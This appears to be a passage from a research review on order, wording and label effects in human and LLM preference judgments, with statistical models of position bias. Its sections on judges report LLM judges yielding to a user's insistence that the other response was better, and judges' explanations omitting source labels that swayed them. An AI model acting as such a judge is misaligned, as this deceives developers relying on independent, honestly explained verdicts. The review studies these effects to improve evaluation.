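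*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares people and LLMs on the same pairs of responses. With the order randomised, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. All three LLM judges favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that people are less biased only if the pairs were shuffled before people voted. If the researchers shuffled them afterwards, the human figure would be about 50% however biased the voters were. The paper's wording, that the order is "randomized, such that" people prefer each position equally, fits shuffling after the vote. The result for the LLMs holds either way, since shuffling makes the two positions equally good on average.

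The clearest human order effect comes from debates, in which two sides argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) balanced the speaking order and found that human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This means they sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time, the opposite of the lean in HelpSteer2-Preference. Some of this effect may come from the arguments rather than their position, because the second speaker can respond to the first, so changing the order can change what is said.

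Even research on how to design labelling tasks can leave position out. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to assess translations one at a time and side by side. Simply choosing the better of two translations took about 60% less time per translation than marking the errors in each one separately, and the translators agreed with each other slightly more. The researchers also compared system rankings and the kinds of errors translators found, but did not report whether the left or right translation won more often.

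### Choice blindness in labellers

Asking labellers to explain their choices is unlikely to reveal a position effect. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites this result and tests a related weakness, choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose. In the original 2005 experiment on choice blindness, people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces.

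Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants saw the two responses side by side, in random positions, and chose the better one. On half of the trials, the next page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label, and participants could not look back at the other response.

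Participants failed to object in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. Wu used LLMs to sort the justifications by which response they described, then checked the results manually.

| What the justification described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected response on the page | 21.0% |
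| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

One participant chose a response that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star" by linking the name to the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment shows that a plausible justification is weak evidence that the label is right, which matters for datasets that collect written justifications, such as HelpSteer2-Preference and SocialArena. The experiment is weaker evidence that the preferences themselves are unstable. Over a third of the justifications still described the original choice, so those participants had apparently remembered something of what they preferred. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap had also noticed the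 manipulation, and described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu never asked participants to judge the same pair again, so the study does not measure how often they would have changed their minds.

Wu also tried a version of this on 15 LLM judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. These rates look much better than the human ones, but unlike the people, the models could reread their earlier answers. When Wu limited the first answer to a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

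None of this shows whether order affected the original choices. Wu could have checked, because the positions were randomised, but the paper does not report how often people chose each side. Even if it did, 1,000 choices would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. That is nearly as large as the lean in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second response won 53.3% of the time instead of 50%.

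## Does the wording of the question change which response wins?

Changing the wording can change the winner, but many rewordings have little effect. LLM judges mostly give the same answers when a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. Larger changes, such as asking for the worse response instead of the better one, can alter verdicts even when the two questions seem equivalent. There is less evidence on people, and the best experiment used a driving game, not chatbot answers. A changed winner isn't always a mistake, because the new question may be about a different quality.

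### Changing the question for people

The driving game comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. After learning the rules, participants saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair. One path can be better than the other because it earned more points in the moves shown, or because it reflects better decisions. The path that earned more points may not be the one that reflects better decisions, just as a winning lottery ticket earns more than a losing one even though buying either was a poor decision.

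The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other in three ways.

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed how each path scored on the standard | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Participants learned to calculate the standard, and the question changed too | 10 | Significant | Significant |
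| Only the question changed | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Even the significant result is fragile, because the statistical test treated every judgment as independent. Each group had only nine people, so one person's habits could affect dozens of judgments.

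A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. One group read "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as its points. The question didn't have that effect to a significant degree, but it significantly shifted choices towards the path with better decisions. The question that asked directly about decision-making had no significant effect. Developers evidently can't assume that a question's wording will have the effect they intend.

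These shifts may not carry over to chat. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models concerns single responses, where the standards they tested largely coincide.

### Checklists and reference scores

Two older experiments did use chatbot outputs. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to check responses for errors, such as false statements and repetition, and then score them overall from 1 to 5. Another group gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error, which the researchers attribute to priming by the checklist.

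However, the first group's overall scores and error checks came from the same people. Someone who dislikes a response may give it a low score and also find more errors in it. The researchers suspected that first impressions influenced the error checks, and that influence would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no effect on the scores. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with error checks from a third group.

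The other experiment concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers rate the readability and coherence of chatbot responses on a scale with no fixed limits. About half of them also saw a reference response with a score of 100. Seeing the reference raised the average rating from 59 to 73 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61 to 69 when they were on separate screens.

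It also raised agreement between raters in three of the four comparisons, but raters can agree more because they share an anchor, without being more accurate. The design doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reference text, and people without a reference had to guess what 100 meant. A rise in every score also wouldn't change which response wins, so this experiment is weaker evidence about preferences than about ratings.

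### Asking for the worse response

When a judge must choose between two responses, asking which is worse is logically the same as asking which is better. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested whether LLM judges treat the two questions as equivalent. They replaced "better" with "worse" in the prompt, reversed the verdict labels to match and changed nothing else. The table shows results on 350 JudgeBench pairs, where a judge got credit only if it identified the correct response in both orders.

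| Judge | Correct when asked for the better | Correct when asked for the worse | Net gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | 8 |

The number of changed verdicts may be higher, because newly wrong verdicts offset some of the newly correct ones. With a shorter prompt, all three judges gained between 4 and 5 percentage points. The judges also gained on a second set of 270 pairs, but less evenly. Gemini gained 6 points, while GPT-4o gained only 0.7, or two pairs.

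Song and colleagues offer two explanations without testing either. One obvious flaw may be enough to identify the worse response, while choosing the better one can require weighing small advantages. Models trained to be agreeable may also be too willing to endorse a weak answer. Part of the gain could come from the scoring rule, which counts verdicts that depend on order as wrong, since the reversed question seems to have produced fewer of them. The experiment did not cover creative writing or open-ended chat, where a response may have no obvious flaw.

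### Rewording the same request

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge ten pairs of responses under two prompts. One prompt told the model that it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Each model judged each pair 20 times per prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair.

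Some of those changes must be due to chance. Even with the same wording, 13.6% of individual verdicts went against the judge's majority. Majorities vary less. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so two majorities of 20 should differ in about 6% of cases, or about one change in this experiment. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the 20 verdicts were drawn from the 50 they were compared with. Five changes still looks like more than chance, but the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

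Other researchers have found less sensitivity to wording. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used five versions of a request to judge a narrator's behaviour, with verbs such as "comment on", "evaluate" and "analyze". Four of the five usually produced the same judgment. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a judge scored the formality of 120 texts from 0 to 1 under three wordings. Correlations between the scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and for 89% of texts the scores varied by less than 0.2. This consistency is good enough for comparing averages, but a change of 0.1 could easily reverse the order of two similar responses.

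The kind of rewording matters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several versions of a labelling prompt intended to mean the same thing. Substituting synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Restructuring the clauses produced results 8 to 28 points away from those of the other versions. Larger models may be less affected by wording. *DeFrame* (2026) studied decisions described in positive or negative terms and found that the gap between the two framings generally shrank with model size, though not in every setting.

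### Labels and added instructions

The labels given to the responses are part of the wording, and they can affect which response a model prefers. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, Padolsey reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes, such as writing "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Response A" and "Response B", could shift the preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference for B by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it, so the letters were probably only part of the cause.

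Telling the judge to avoid position bias could make the bias worse. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points, but its effects differed with other labels. Padolsey gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so these figures are best read as a reason to test each prompt.

Labels that describe a response's source affect the judge more. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges chose the first response up to 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. For "human" against "unknown", the difference was 7 points. Judges also favoured responses with a recent date, and their explanations rarely mentioned any of these labels. Two models that did mention the dates still shifted their choices by 37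 and 32 points. An expert source can be a sensible reason to trust a claim, but a developer who wants to know which text is better should leave the source out.

Telling the judge what will follow from its evaluation can also affect the verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses fixed and varied one sentence in the judge's prompt about these consequences. The judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning did not mention the sentence. Leniency matters most when a response has to pass a threshold, because it may not change the winner if both responses benefit equally. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines the related problem of earlier scores left in the prompt.

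### Telling a judge what it chose

The LLM judges in Wu's choice-blindness study usually rejected the calm but false claim that they had preferred the other response. They were much more likely to accept a message that acknowledged their real choice but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models that received this message without a coding error, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%.

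These results are compatible, because the conversation shows which response the judge chose but can't prove that a user's opinion is wrong. That opinion may even be useful information if the response is for that user, but it is a problem if the developer wanted an independent judgment.

DeepSeek-R1 accepted false claims much more often when its first answer contained no reasoning, but this was not typical. Only four of the 15 models showed a significant increase. Six still rejected almost all false claims, and one became more resistant to them.

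Wu also reports that judges gave up weak preferences more readily than strong ones. But Wu classed a preference as weak whenever the judge had chosen the response that the dataset's human labellers rejected. This measures whether the judge disagreed with the labellers, not how weak the preference was, so some of the reversals may have been corrections.

### Rating responses or choosing between them

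A developer can ask judges to score each response or to choose between two. If both methods measure the same preference, the response with the higher score should also win the comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo score each response from 1 to 7 and separately compare the same responses in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The two methods gave different results on about 60% of pairs, but most of those differences involved a tie.

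| Result of scoring and choosing | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Tie both times | 13% | 28% |
| Tie in one method only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

When people's scores and choices both produced a winner, the two winners differed about a third of the time. People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the table gives 63% agreement between scoring and choosing. Switching methods therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching people, and these figures alone don't show that the method changed anyone's preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers also counted a choice as a tie if it changed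 with the order of the responses, so some of its mismatch is a position effect.

A second experiment offers better evidence. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%. When people scored responses instead, the score-trained model's picks did better by 0.7 percentage points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

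People may use different criteria when choosing between responses than when scoring them. In one of the paper's examples, people who chose liked a response for being dense with information, while people who scored marked it down for that. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with scorers favouring density and choosers favouring accuracy, so the examples don't establish a general rule.

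Later work suggests that choices are more sensitive than scores, both to irrelevant features and to real flaws. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that LLM judges like but that don't make a response better. This flipped about 35% of choices, compared with 9% of absolute scores. But scores may change less partly because they are too coarse to register small differences. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a judge of recorded speech gave louder and normal versions the same average score, yet chose the louder one 59% of the time. Scoring also made judges worse at spotting real flaws in the near-identical research proposals discussed earlier.

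The format of the scale can matter as well. Padolsey found that one item's average sexism rating was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. But A meant high sexism, so the second scale also ran in the opposite direction, and either the letters or the reversal could explain the gap.

### When a new wording asks a new question

Some changes of wording should not change the winner. If a judge picks response A both when asked which is better and when asked which is worse, at least one verdict is wrong. The same is true if the winner changes when the responses are renamed "ID_123" and "ID_456". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes the broader point that an apparent difference in values cannot be interpreted if an equivalent format would reverse it.

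Other wording changes specify a different criterion, such as safety instead of helpfulness. The driving-game researchers made this kind of change deliberately, so they wanted the choices to shift.

"Which is better?" leaves the labeller to decide how much accuracy, clarity and tone should count, so it is not a neutral baseline for other wordings. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered people's overall scores much more than factual errors did. If a checklist made labellers pay more attention to the facts, different responses would win some comparisons, and a developer who cared about accuracy should welcome that change.

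A developer could use this argument to excuse any effect of wording by saying that the new question measured a new preference. The explanation is credible only if it predicts which pairs will change and in which direction.

### A test for harmless rewording

A test can start by measuring how often judgments disagree when the wording stays the same. Suppose that a judge picks response A with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. Two independent judgments under the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two under the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If one judgment uses each wording, they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording rates leaves

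$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

The extra disagreement, averaged over all pairs, is zero only if the wording makes no difference to any of them. With human labellers, *p* and *q* can be the shares who would choose A, so nobody has to judge a pair twice. The order of the responses should be random under both wordings.

This measure is not very sensitive. A wording that moves every probability by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point of disagreement, so a small study could easily miss it. The developer should also include two kinds of pairs designed to reveal the cause:

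- In a clear pair, one response is better in every way that matters, for example because the other is a copy with an added error. No reasonable change of criterion should reverse the winner.
- In a trade-off pair, each response has a different strength, such as accuracy or readability. Before collecting judgments, the developer writes down which response each wording should favour.

If changing the wording raises the predicted response's win rate from 50% to 60%, about 400 independent judgments per wording give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

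| What happens to the verdicts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They change no more than when the same wording is repeated | The rewording is harmless |
| They change on clear pairs | The wording confuses or misleads the judge |
| They change on trade-off pairs as predicted | The criterion has changed |
| They follow a label or position, whatever the response contains | A presentation effect |

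The developer can also write two wordings for each criterion, such as two for safety and two for helpfulness. Two wordings for the same criterion should produce the same winner more often than two wordings for different criteria. Another check is to ask the reverse question, a survey technique that *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends for detecting contradictory labels.

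A statistical model can combine these comparisons if it allows for a change of criterion. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model a judge's log-odds of choosing a response with separate terms for the pair, the judge and the conditions, which include both swapping the order and making the rubric stricter. The term for each pair stays fixed across conditions, and a new condition adds the same amount to every pair's log-odds. But a stricter rubric might help accurate responses and hurt careless ones, which a single constant can't represent. Letting the condition's effect depend on differences between the responses, such as which is more accurate, would solve this.

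A predicted shift on trade-off pairs shows that the criterion changed, but the new criterion may not be the right one. The developer still has to decide which quality the labels should measure, and more judgments under either wording won't settle that.

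## Why does the order of two items matter, and how is it modelled?

Order may change a judge's decision, as when the judge gives every close call to the first item, or it may change how good each item seems. One number per judge can correct for order if it only changes the decision, but if it changes how good the items seem, the right correction depends on the items.

In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, reported that people who compare two things in succession tend to overestimate one of them relative to the other. Psychologists call this the time-order error, and they call it positive if people overestimate the first item and negative if they overestimate the second. Researchers have since found it in judgments of weight, loudness, brightness and duration, and in judgments of which item people like better.

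### Order effects in product tests

Product testers have found order effects in both directions, and sometimes none. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) reviews the early studies. In 1969 Berdy combined six tests of cakes and breakfast cereal and found that two-thirds of people chose whichever product they had tried first. The same year Day found no order effect in 15 tests covering every pairing of six experimental foods. In 1972 Penny and colleagues examined 247 food tests. The second product led by at least two percentage points in 115 of them, and the first led by that much in 60.

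Penny and colleagues gave no sample sizes, and a two-point lead can easily arise by chance. But chance should favour both positions equally, so a split of 115 to 60 is very unlikely if order made no difference. In their 216 tests of household products and toiletries, the pattern was reversed, with the first product ahead in 85 and the second in 50. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on what people are testing.

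Day suspected that order had no effect on the six foods because they were so different. An earlier whiskey experiment supports this. In 1956 Mitchell tested four pairs of samples, ranging from very different to identical. The preference for the first sample was not significant for the most different pair, but it grew as the samples became more alike and was strongest when they were identical.

Hunt then analysed a much larger test, in which 8,000 people at ten American shopping malls each compared two chewing gums. They chewed each gum for 12 minutes, with a glass of mineral water and a six-minute break in between. Each gum came first equally often, so without an order effect half of the people should have preferred the first one they tried. But 63.4% did when the gums were unlabelled, and 58.2% did when the brand names were visible. Order may have mattered less with visible brand names because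 people could also base their choice on the brand.

The effect also varied with the question. Among people given unlabelled gums, 66% said the first had the better aroma, but only about 54% said it was softer or sweeter. When asked which gum stuck more to their teeth, 57% chose the second. A habit of answering "the first one" can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised the first gum's share on every question. People seem to have thought better of the first gum, although nearly half expressed no preference on the question about sticking.

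The order effect may be partly physical, because people had already been chewing gum for 12 minutes when they started the second gum. Mitchell found that the preference for the first whiskey disappeared if people drank another sample before the pair. Language models don't get taste fatigue, so the size of an order effect in a taste test is a poor guide to its size in an LLM judge. The statistical models are easier to apply to LLM judges, because they describe how choices change with order whatever the cause.

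### Thurstone's model with a shifted criterion

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. Suppose the impressions of two items vary around their true qualities, $q_1$ for the first and $q_2$ for the second, and the first impression minus the second follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A judge without an order effect chooses the first item whenever this difference is above zero.

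An order effect appears if the judge uses a different cut-off, or criterion, *c*. The judge then chooses the first item only if its impression exceeds the other by more than *c*, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_1-q_2-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A negative criterion *c* favours the first item. If σ is 1 and *c* is −0.3, the first of two equally good items wins 62% of the time. An item that is better by 1 wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 76% when it comes second.

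In this model the judge's impressions are right on average, and order affects only the decision. Psychologists call this a response bias. A football referee who saw every tackle accurately but gave doubtful ones to the home side would have a similar bias.

### Bradley–Terry with a position term

The Bradley–Terry model can be derived from the same process by assuming a different kind of noise. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) credits this result to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 replaced the bell curves with extreme-value distributions, which have one long tail. The difference between two such impressions follows the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. Shifting the criterion then adds a constant to the log-odds.

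Davidson and Beaver introduced this constant in 1977. Their version is easiest to follow with the positive ratings that Bradley used for taste tests. Call the ratings $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, and multiply the rating of whichever item comes first by a number γ. If item *i* comes first, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma\pi_i}{\gamma\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The odds of a win for *i* are therefore $\gamma\pi_i/\pi_j$. Taking logarithms, and writing $s$ for the logarithm of a rating and β for the logarithm of γ, gives

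$$\text{log-odds that } i \text{ wins} = \begin{cases} s_i-s_j+\beta & \text{if } i \text{ comes first}\\ s_i-s_j-\beta & \text{if } i \text{ comes second}\end{cases}$$

This β is the position term. It also determines the net first-position preference, since for two equally good items

$$D = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

The β of 0.5 in the earlier flip-rate example gives a D of 0.24. If the gums in each pair had been equally good, Hunt's results would imply a β of 0.55 without brand names and 0.33 with them. The true values are probably a little higher, because order changes fewer choices when one gum is clearly better.

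Mitchell's whiskey results fit the same pattern. Order effects would be larger between similar items even if β were constant, so the results do not show that the position term itself varies.

The model depends only on the gap between the two scores, so order should matter as much between two excellent answers as between two terrible ones with the same gap.

### Hellström's sensation-weighting model

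The psychologist Åke Hellström disputed this in 1979. In the sensation-weighting model, order changes the impressions themselves. Each impression is a blend of the item and a reference level, which is roughly what the judge would expect from an item of that kind. Patching, Englund and Hellström (2008), in *Time- and space-order effects in timed brightness discrimination of paired visual stimuli*, give the formula as

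$$d = k\{[s_1\psi_1+(1-s_1)\psi_{r1}]-[s_2\psi_2+(1-s_2)\psi_{r2}]\}$$

The judge favours the first item if *d* is positive. The ψ terms are the perceived magnitudes of the two items and their reference levels, and *k* sets the scale. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the weights the judge gives the items (not Bradley–Terry scores).

A simpler version is enough to show how it works. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the qualities of the items, $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights, and *R* a reference level that both share. *Duration discrimination* also includes a constant *b* for ordinary response bias. With *k* at 1, this gives

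$$d = [w_1X_1+(1-w_1)R]-[w_2X_2+(1-w_2)R]+b$$

If both items have the same quality *X*, most of this cancels, leaving

$$d=(w_1-w_2)(X-R)+b$$

Suppose the first item has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1, with *R* and *b* at zero. Two items of quality 2 then make impressions of 1.6 and 2, so the judge leans towards the second. Two items of quality −2 make impressions of −1.6 and −2, so the judge leans towards the first. The lower weight makes the first item seem more ordinary, which hurts it when both items are good and helps it when both are bad.

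Hellström, in *Time-order effects for aesthetic preference*, suggests that a judge might do this because the memory of the first item may be noisy or incomplete by the time of the comparison, and filling the gaps with a typical value makes the judgment more accurate overall. He also cites a 1967 experiment by Koh in which people preferred the second of two equally pleasant pieces of music but the first of two equally unpleasant ones.

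His own experiments used colour patterns with 32 students and short jingles with 30 people. In both, the second item had significantly more weight than the first, but the average preference for it was not significant. A researcher who only counted how often people chose each position would have missed the effect.

Hellström also applies the model to a survey experiment from 1995. Only 35% of students found tennis more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, compared with 77% when it named soccer first. The effect was reversed for teachers, as 55% of students found male teachers more empathic than female teachers when the question named men first, but only 12% did when it named women first. Sensation weighting fits both results if students liked sports more than average and teachers less. However, Hellström assumed these attitudes to explain the results, and the same pattern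 could have other causes.

Findings from other preference studies differ on which item gets more weight and on whether weights are the right explanation. Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, describe earlier experiments in which people chose between written statements such as "apple I like more than pear". Participants tended to prefer the item they read first when both were attractive and the one they read second when both were unattractive, the reverse of Koh's result. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that coming first helped even when the options were criminals. This fits a constant preference for the first position better than either pattern of weights.

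### What each model predicts

The difference between the models becomes clear when a judge sees the same pair in both orders. Take *d* as the log-odds of choosing the first item, and call the items A and B. Under sensation weighting, the log-odds of choosing A are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{A first:}\quad & w_1A-w_2B+(w_2-w_1)R+b\\ \text{A second:}\quad & w_2A-w_1B-(w_2-w_1)R-b\end{aligned}$$

Half the difference between these two lines is the advantage of coming first:

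$$(w_1-w_2)\left(\frac{A+B}{2}-R\right)+b$$

This replaces β. It depends on the average quality of the pair, but not on the gap between the items. If the weights are equal, only *b* is left and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a constant position term.

The table compares the two models with β set to −0.4, the weights set to 0.8 and 1, and *R* and *b* set to zero. Thurstone's model with a shifted criterion would give nearly the same results as the constant β.

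| Quality of first item | Quality of second item | First chosen, constant β | First chosen, sensation weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 10% |

The last two rows show one pair in both orders. The two models make similar predictions for this pair despite its wide gap, because its average quality is 2, where their predictions happen to match. The first four rows have no gap, yet the predictions differ by up to 20 percentage points.

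An experiment to decide between the models therefore needs pairs of low, medium and high average quality, each shown in both orders. The researcher can then regress the log-odds of choosing the first item on the difference between the two scores and on their average. If the average has no effect, a constant β is enough. Comparing close pairs with distant ones won't distinguish the models, because both predict that order changes more choices when the items are close.

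### Shifted curves and changed slopes

Psychophysicists also often study order effects by keeping one item fixed, varying the other, and plotting how often people choose the varied item as it improves. This produces an S-shaped curve for each order.

A constant β moves the whole curve sideways without changing its steepness. If the fixed item has a quality of 2 and β is −0.4, the varied item needs a quality of 2.4 to win half the time when it comes first, but only 1.6 when it comes second. Researchers call this shift a Type A effect.

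Unequal weights also change the slope, which is a Type B effect. With weights of 0.8 for the first item and 1 for the second, the judge is less sensitive to the quality of the first item. Raising the varied item's chance of winning from 25% to 75% therefore takes an improvement of 2.7 when it comes first and 2.2 when it comes second. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) describes both effects in experiments where people judged which of two intervals lasted longer.

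A rival explanation of the change in slope is the internal reference model. In the version given by *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, the judge compares the second item with a running average, *I*, that combines the first item with earlier ones:

$$I_n = g\,I_{n-1}+(1-g)X_{1,n}$$

Here *n* is the trial number and *g* is the share of $I_n$ that comes from past trials. The judge chooses the first item if $I_n - X_{2,n}$ is greater than a criterion. With *g* at 0.2, the first item has a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1, as in the example above. But this model cannot give the first item more weight than the second, and *Duration discrimination* notes that some experimental results seem to require a greater weight on the first.

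In AI comparisons, a Type B effect would mean that the same improvement to a response counts for more in one position than in the other. A Bradley–Terry model with a single β cannot represent this effect.

### Tests of a constant order effect

Patching and colleagues tested the constant order effect with spots of light. Forty people saw two spots in succession, 0.4 to 3.2 seconds apart, and said which was brighter. The researchers varied the pair's average brightness separately from the difference in brightness, which is necessary to test the two models.

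At the longest delay, people called the first spot brighter about 53% of the time for the dimmest pairs and 43% for the brightest. A constant β would give the same percentage for both. In estimates of each person's weights, the second spot had significantly more weight than the first at all four delays.

Their more direct test was less convincing. They fitted the choices to the difference between the two brightnesses and to their sum. If β is constant, the sum should have no effect. At the two longest delays, the sum had p-values of about 0.06 and 0.07, which appear to be one-sided. Two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.13.

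Another 40 people saw the two spots side by side at the same time. For them, average brightness made no systematic difference, so a constant would have been adequate. A later study, *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size*, again found order effects that changed in size and direction with the magnitude and separation of the stimuli. It's hard to say which arrangement is closer to judging AI responses. A labeller usually has both responses on the screen but must read one before the other. An LLM judge also processes them in sequence, though it can draw on both when it gives its verdict.

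Chess provides a larger test with the same mathematics. White moves first and has a small advantage, which might be greater for stronger players because they make better use of it. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, replaces the constant advantage with

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_0+\alpha_1\frac{\theta_i+\theta_j}{2}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the players' strengths. Like the order effect under sensation weighting, this is a constant plus a multiple of the pair's average, so the same formula could test an LLM judge.

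In 24,888 games from the US Open, Glickman estimated $\alpha_0$ at 0.363 and $\alpha_1$ at 0.037. White therefore wins 54.5% of decisive games between two average players and 55.4% between two strong ones. The 95% interval for $\alpha_1$ runs from 0.000 to 0.074, so the evidence that the advantage grows with strength is borderline. Glickman's measure of overall fit gives much stronger evidence for a varying advantage, but it may be unreliable here because it also ranks a model with no advantage for White above one with a constant advantage, even though $\alpha_0$ is clearly greater than zero.

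### Does one β fit an LLM judge?

Using a single β for an LLM judge means assuming that order gives the same log-odds advantage on every pair, whether the responses are both good or both bad. It also means assuming that the judge is equally sensitive to quality in both positions. In the terms used above, this model allows a Type A effect but no Type B effect.

*DIAL* makes this assumption for 21 judges, using Davidson and Beaver's model. Its data include judgments of both orders of each comparison, from three public benchmarks. The estimated position terms differ in sign and vary widely in size across judges. This variation supports using a separate β for each judge, but does not test whether one β is enough for all of a judge's pairs.

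*DIAL* simulates judges whose position effect varies randomly from pair to pair, then fits a model that assumes the effect is constant. As the variation increased to a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the estimated β rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Ignoring order gave an error of 0.68, so even a constant position term was much better than none. But the simulated variation was unrelated to response quality. Under sensation weighting, the errors would depend on quality and push good pairs and bad pairs in opposite directions.

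Earlier studies suggest that a single constant β is too simple for some judges. The order effect differs between tasks, and it also seems to vary within a single benchmark. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 changed its preference on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs when the responses were swapped, but it had almost no overall lean toward either position. A constant β would therefore have to be close to zero, and swapping the responses would have the same effect as repeating the prompt. But the strongest judges' answers to a repeated prompt varied too little to account for that many changes.

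The extra flips suggest that order helped the first response on some pairs and the second on others. They don't establish that sensation weighting is the reason, because MT-Bench includes several kinds of question, from writing to maths, and GPT-4 could have had a different constant for each.

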